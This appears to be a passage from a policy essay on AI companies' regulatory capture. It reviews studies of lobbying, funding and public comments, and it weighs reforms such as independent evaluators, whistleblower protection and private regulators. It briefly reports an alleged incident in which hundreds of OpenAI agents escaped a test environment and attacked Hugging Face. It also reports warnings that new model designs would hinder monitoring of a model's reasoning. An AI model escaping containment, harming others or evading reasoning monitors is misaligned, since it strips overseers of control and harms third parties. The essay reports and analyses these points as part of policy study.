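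The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and other goals included innovation, fairness, privacy and legal certainty. A law that serves one goal may set back another, so people who agree on how companies influenced a law can still disagree about whether it was capture.

### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Headlines about this result could easily mislead, because the number depends on what the researchers counted and where they looked.

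Birhane and colleagues used two sets of articles. Researchers had shared the first 25, all about regulation and the industry's arguments about it, in a private discussion forum. Reuters published the other 75 around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025. The team filtered the Reuters articles by words in their titles, such as "antitrust", "regulation" and the names of large companies, and then drew a sample.

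The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. Moves between government and companies, in either direction, appeared in 24% and 5%. These figures reflect what journalists wrote about and which stories the researchers had noticed, so they are not estimates of how common each tactic is. Neither set would include private meetings that were never disclosed.

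Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and entirely different ones for the other 35. They then discussed every difference and dropped any label they could not agree had enough evidence. This is an accepted way to code difficult texts, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could have reached a different total.

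Most of the 27 mechanisms are actions companies take, whether or not they succeed. They include hyping a technology, complaining publicly that rules are unfair and disregarding existing law. A company may break copyright law without influencing anyone who writes or enforces it. The study does not measure whether a tactic changed a rule, or whether the change hurt the public.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling their work descriptive and saying that it does not measure the extent of capture or its causes. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* also includes a statement that the researchers cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. But Birhane and colleagues also say in the paper that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which goes beyond what the count supports.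 The list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to which meetings, jobs and payments investigators could look into when they study a particular law.

Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that companies or officials used to justify less regulation. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). People can make either argument in good faith, and sometimes it is correct.

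### Industry money and academic research

Birhane and colleagues also review research on how academics come to depend on the industry, the problem *The Grey Hoodie Project* described. Companies pay professors who keep their university posts, sponsor doctoral students and conferences, and control much of the computing power and data that AI research needs. One of the conferences they sponsor, on fairness and accountability in AI, published the study by Birhane and colleagues.

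Industry money can influence the evidence that reaches policymakers without changing any researcher's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them. Suppose that 50 researchers favor a strict law and 50 oppose it, and each writes one paper a year. If a company funds 20 of the opponents so that each can write two, legislators will see 70 papers against the law and 50 for it, and will get a distorted picture of expert opinion even though every author is honest.

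Research on tobacco and other industries gives good reason to worry that funding affects researchers' conclusions. Much of the evidence Birhane and colleagues cite on AI concerns who pays, who has the computers and who works for whom, rather than what researchers conclude. Showing that the money biased academics' findings would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers who studied similar questions, while accounting for how companies choose whom to fund.

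Industry-funded researchers can also be the best-informed critics. Many of the people who first warned about harms from large models, including Timnit Gebru at Google, worked for the companies that built them. Her dismissal suggests that an employer's power over a researcher may matter more than the source of the research funding.

### What companies tell federal agencies

When a US agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite and consider public comments. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026).

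Researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. If companies dominated the process because they had better evidence, their comments should have contained more of it than other comments did.

Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited many more laws and government documents than their members did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

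About half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Businesses cited their own work about as often as other commenters did, but 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues present that comparison as a lead for further research.

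The study finds little support for the idea that public comments alone allow industry to capture regulators' information. This is a useful correction, but the study misses some of the ways companies might do so. Because it compares comments of equal length, it would not detect an advantage that a company gained by writing much longer ones. It also counts citations, but the facts that give a developer the most power over a regulator, such as internal test results, may have no citation because nobody outside the company has seen them.

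Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals had not led to rules. A company that can arrange a private meeting may also put little effort into its public comment.

### What would prove capture?

In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the regulator satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railroads had captured the agency. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

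Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily, and they criticize scholars who infer it from who benefits. For example, one economist noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and concluded that the companies now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have lasted because American laws are hard to change or because the public liked it. OpenAI's acceptance of SB 53 after opposing earlier California legislation could be explained in any of these ways.

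Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* discusses how hard it is to demonstrate capture, even where agency decisions correlate with what an industry wants. A convincing case needs three things:

- **A benchmark for the public interest.** The critic has to say what a good rule would have looked like, specifically enough that someone could show the critic to be wrong.
- **A causal path.** Drafts, letters, meetings or testimony should connect the companies' actions to the change in the rule.
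- **A counterfactual.** There must be good reason to think that the rule would have been better if the companies had not intervened.

The most important episodes in American AI policy meet these tests unevenly:

| Episode | Was the result worse for the public? | Did companies cause it? | What would have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to SB 1047, 2024 | Disputed | Partly; its sponsor credited Anthropic | The governor vetoed the bill even after the changes |
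| Removal of audits from SB 53, 2025 | Probably, if audits work | Unclear; industry groups lobbied against the bill | The governor might have vetoed a stricter bill |
| Weakening of New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Probably | Partly; the president had also threatened states | The governor might have vetoed the original |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | It would have been | Companies lobbied for it | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 |
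| White House accord, 2026 | Unclear | Largely; Meta's chief executive reportedly wrote the first draft | Congress might have acted sooner, or not at all |

Wiener's public statement about SB 1047 is the best evidence of a causal path, but the bill never became law, and people who cared about safety disagreed about whether the amendments improved it. The benchmark is clearer for SB 53 because Illinois later required the kind of audit that California had dropped, which shows that a large state could enact one. California's governor might still have rejected the requirement, since he had vetoed a bill with an audit requirement a year before.

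New York's RAISE Act is the strongest candidate for regulatory capture in AI. The legislature had already passed a stricter version, so the final one can be compared with a real bill rather than a critic's ideal, although a skeptic could argue that the original was unworkable. Records of the governor's negotiations could show how much industry lobbying influenced her changes compared with her other reasons.

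Even if the industry was responsible for those changes, New York still has more protection than it would have with no law. Moss and Carpenter would call this weak capture, in which special interests make a rule less useful to the public than it could have been. In strong capture, which they suspect is much less common, the rule does more harm than having no rule. The evidence makes weak capture plausible in New York and possible in California. It does not establish strong capture in any of these episodes, and none produced a law that has visibly kept a competitor out of the market.

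The distinction is less helpful when the industry defeats a bill altogether, because there is no rule to assess. Critics who think SB 1047 would have prevented a disaster can reasonably consider its veto worse for the public than anything that happened to the RAISE Act, although nobody has shown that the companies' opposition caused the veto.

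## Proposals for reducing the conflict

Conflict-of-interest rules normally apply before anyone has done anything wrong. Reformers can likewise address the conflict in AI policy without first proving that companies have captured a law. But most of their proposals give someone new power over AI companies, which then have a reason to influence whoever holds that power too.

### Publishing lobbying positions beside commitments

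Lyon and his colleagues want companies to disclose their political activity and make it consistent with their public statements. Lawmakers could require a routine filing in which a developer lists each safety commitment next to the bills it supports or opposes on the same subject, the amendments it has requested and the trade groups it pays. An outside reviewer would then check whether the developer's political activity matches its commitments.

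A confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October 2026 suggests what such a filing might reveal. Anthropic had been showing the draft to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that these limits might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented a policy framework that the company had been promoting openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*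 (2026).

Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline for legislation that seems stricter. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it includes risk assessments before training, government authority to block models deemed unsafe, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may have meant the outline to add to the draft. A filing would let outsiders see which text Anthropic's lobbyists were now recommending.

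Deciding whether a company's positions agree with each other would be harder. Anthropic compared its draft with its own framework, while Hashim compared the draft with Anthropic's warnings about danger. A company could also pass the check by making its commitments vaguer, because a promise to support "sensible regulation" is consistent with almost any lobbying. If the company chose and paid the reviewer, the reviewer would have a reason to be lenient.

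Most experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency rules alone would curb industry influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, though another cited the federal lobbying disclosure law as a strictly enforced rule that works. Still, disclosure imposes little burden, and the public could criticize Anthropic's draft only because someone leaked it.

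### Shareholdings, job moves and standards committees

Separation rules remove conflicts of interest rather than just disclosing them. Congress could require officials who regulate AI to sell their AI investments, with no waivers like the ones David Sacks received, and to wait a year or two after leaving government before joining an AI developer. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter, better-enforced limits on the jobs officials can take after government. One academic told them that ethics offices review conflicts in AI less rigorously than in older fields because the offices often know too little about the industry. Wei and colleagues also suggest better pay and working conditions for regulators, which would give them less reason to leave.

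Exceptions can weaken these rules. If an agency may waive them for people with rare skills, almost any AI expert could qualify, and companies would have a reason to lobby whoever grants the waivers.

Another proposal is to limit industry seats on the committees that write technical standards. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites research on American accounting standards which found that industry groups supplied 60 to 65% of the responses to consultation papers. Unlike most charities, companies can afford to send engineers to meetings for years. But a limit on company employees would achieve little if academics with company funding took the remaining seats, so the limit would have to cover them too.

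Hadfield and Clark's more basic objection to relying on these committees is that even a more balanced one would have no democratic mandate to settle questions such as what counts as discrimination. A 2021 international standard on bias in AI, for example, sets out statistical measures of unfairness, although courts decide whether someone has discriminated by weighing evidence and earlier cases.

### A government that can check for itself

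Officials who can test a model themselves do not have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. Wei and colleagues say government and civil society urgently need to build this capacity, and they mention full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

The United States has little of this capacity. Its center for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent more than that on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

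Two former officials also said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the administration could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope a closer link to the president will bring more money. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish results would make political pressure harder to apply.

Technical staff also need access to evidence. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and will keep working with his office, according to The Vanguard USA's *California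 AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims, but the dispute shows that even a large state with subpoena power may struggle to get the evidence it wants from a developer.

Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors, and better access to computing power for academics. A government could pay for this with a levy on AI developers, provided that the developers had no say in who received the money. Researchers who hoped for a job at one of those companies would still have a reason to soften their criticism.

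### Auditors and resident evaluators

An auditor can supply expertise that the government lacks, but the client usually chooses and pays the auditor. Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies rated risky securities as safe while the issuers of those securities were paying them. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them.

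The best evidence for a remedy comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a set fee from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so rechecking audits of AI companies would be harder.

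Anthropic's draft bill would not go this far. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator could still worry about losing the next contract. If the department assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund, a developer could not punish a critical evaluator by hiring another.

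The most ambitious voluntary arrangement so far began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

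*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer.

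METR's November report counts against the harshest version of this criticism, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast the company's research was accelerating. But METR had no power to make Anthropic act on that disagreement.

Government evaluators would have more authority, and a company could not dismiss them. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal proposals that Transformer counted in December 2026, would place such evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But Kwak's account of how regulators absorb an industry's outlook came from studying finance, so rotating examiners between companies every year or two would be a sensible precaution. Staffing would also be difficult for a country that spends $10 million a year on its testing center.

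### Protecting insiders: the OpenAI dismissals

Much of what an evaluator needs to know comes from employees, who can lose their jobs for talking. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three say they warned colleagues about new model designs that would make it harder to read a model's reasoning and catch misbehavior.

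OpenAI says that the researchers broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It began investigating after a news report about the secret design of its Astra model. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some had exchanged disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR with its investigation. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

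The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a proposal on model design with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it first. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that "talking to METR was my job" (post reproduced in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, using access she had asked it to remove almost a year earlier. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

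Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company would cite confidentiality whether it wanted to silence critics or had found a real breach, and in the second case it might have legal reasons to keep the details private. Either way, the dismissals may discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. The researchers said they feared this effect, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

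In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three safety researchers the company fired asked it to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let safety researchers talk to outside experts. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Publishing those rules would be better evidence that OpenAI agreed, because employees could hold the company to them.

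Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model design. Clear permission protects staff, but the OpenAI researchers' warnings were about model design, so Anthropic's exception could block similar warnings.

A law could go further by protecting employees who talk to an approved evaluator as well as those who report to the government. If a company dismissed one of them, a judge could examine the company's evidence in private. This would protect real trade secrets without letting the company alone decide what counts as one. Stronger protection has support in Congress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Anthropic's draft bill would protect them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*,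 Wiblin sees signs of a majority large enough to override a presidential veto.

### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can write technical rules fast enough, and they don't want companies to write their own. Under their plan, the government sets the results it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and method, and the government revokes the license of any that fails to achieve the required results. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

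*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this plan but makes it voluntary. A developer that passes a private body's yearly audit is protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully. Ball compares AI developers to phone companies, which victims of phone fraud cannot sue.

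| | Public regulator | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules? | A government agency | Licensed private regulators | Licensed private bodies |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | Yes, but they choose their regulator | No |
| Where would companies apply pressure? | The agency's staff, budget and leaders | Private regulators that need clients, and the officials who license them | Private bodies that need clients, the licensing commission, and lawmakers who fear that developers will opt out |

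Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. Their main safeguard is government oversight of results, which works best when the results are easy to count. A government can compare accident rates for self-driving cars, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to happen before it acts. For that danger, they propose that a group of experts judge whether a private regulator's tests justify high confidence in a model's safety. Companies would then have a strong interest in who was chosen for that group.

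Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. This advantage largely disappears for frontier AI, which has few developers. They accept that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI.

Ball would discourage lax private regulators by making their clients share the penalty. If the commission revokes a private body's license, every developer that body certified loses its protection from lawsuits, so developers have a reason to avoid careless bodies. He would also consider making the body's staff sell their AI investments and limiting how many staff come from the industry. But the shared penalty could backfire if most large developers used the same body. The commission might hesitate to revoke its license and expose them all to lawsuits at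 once, which would make that body the safest choice for every developer.

How the government pays private regulators matters too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which developers see how carefully a regulator inspects before they decide how safe to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful inspection costs a regulator $1 million and the government pays it $5 million for each violation it finds. Developers with a careful regulator behave well, so it finds nothing and loses $1 million. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying regulators always, except when the government discovers that they missed a violation. A careful regulator then keeps $4 million. A careless one, whose clients all cut corners, expects $5 million × (1 − q), where q is the chance that the government discovers the failure. Careful inspection pays only if

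4 > 5 × (1 − q), or q > 0.2.

Private regulation can add to public capacity but doesn't replace it, because the government must still be able to find at least one in five of the violations that private regulators miss.

California recently enacted a law that sets up a framework for independent organizations to verify AI systems, and another that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November 2026, a group of advisers that included Hadfield recommended that the state set the baseline safety standards itself and make independent testing compulsory, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would give companies less room to choose a lenient standard, though they might still look for testers who apply it loosely.

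### Election money and the choice to abstain

Congress cannot ban AI companies from spending on elections, because *Citizens United* protects independent political spending by corporations. Lower courts have extended its reasoning to donations to super PACs. Congress may still require disclosure, which the Supreme Court upheld in the same case, and ban companies from giving money directly to federal candidates. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules, better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates and, eventually, an end to the legal framework that permits unlimited spending. Ending that framework would require a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Court.

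Disclosure would at least let voters connect donations to legislation. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican whom an Anthropic-backed group supported in her primary, helped write an outline of AI safety legislation that Rep. Sara Jacobs's office released in November 2026. Because Anthropic chose to disclose its donations, voters can consider whether that support and Maloy's work on the outline are related, but they can't do this for legislators who benefit from nonprofits with secret donors. Many of the legislators who would have to pass a disclosure law, however, won with such help.

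A company can also promise to stay out of elections. This means little if its leaders donate instead, as OpenAI's president did, so a serious promise would also cover senior executives.

Anthropic has argued that it could not stay out of political spending while well-funded opponents of regulation spent freely. If only cautious companies abstain, candidates hear mainly from the others. Without Anthropic's donations, Public First would have had much less money, and there is no evidence that Leading the Future's donors would have stopped giving if Anthropic had.

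A company that stays out of elections can still publish test results, testify and comment on bills, which are the activities its special knowledge best justifies. Regulation also has other supporters, as the 2026 votes against data centers suggest, though they may have less influence in primaries, where few people vote.

A company could also promise to stop funding political groups if its opponents did the same. Anthropic, for example, could make this offer to the main donors to Leading the Future. Since the two sides' spending partly cancels out, both might save money and lose little influence. Secret donations would make the agreement hard to check, and investors who want the lightest possible rules might refuse. But Anthropic would risk little by making the offer publicly, because it could keep giving until the other side accepted.
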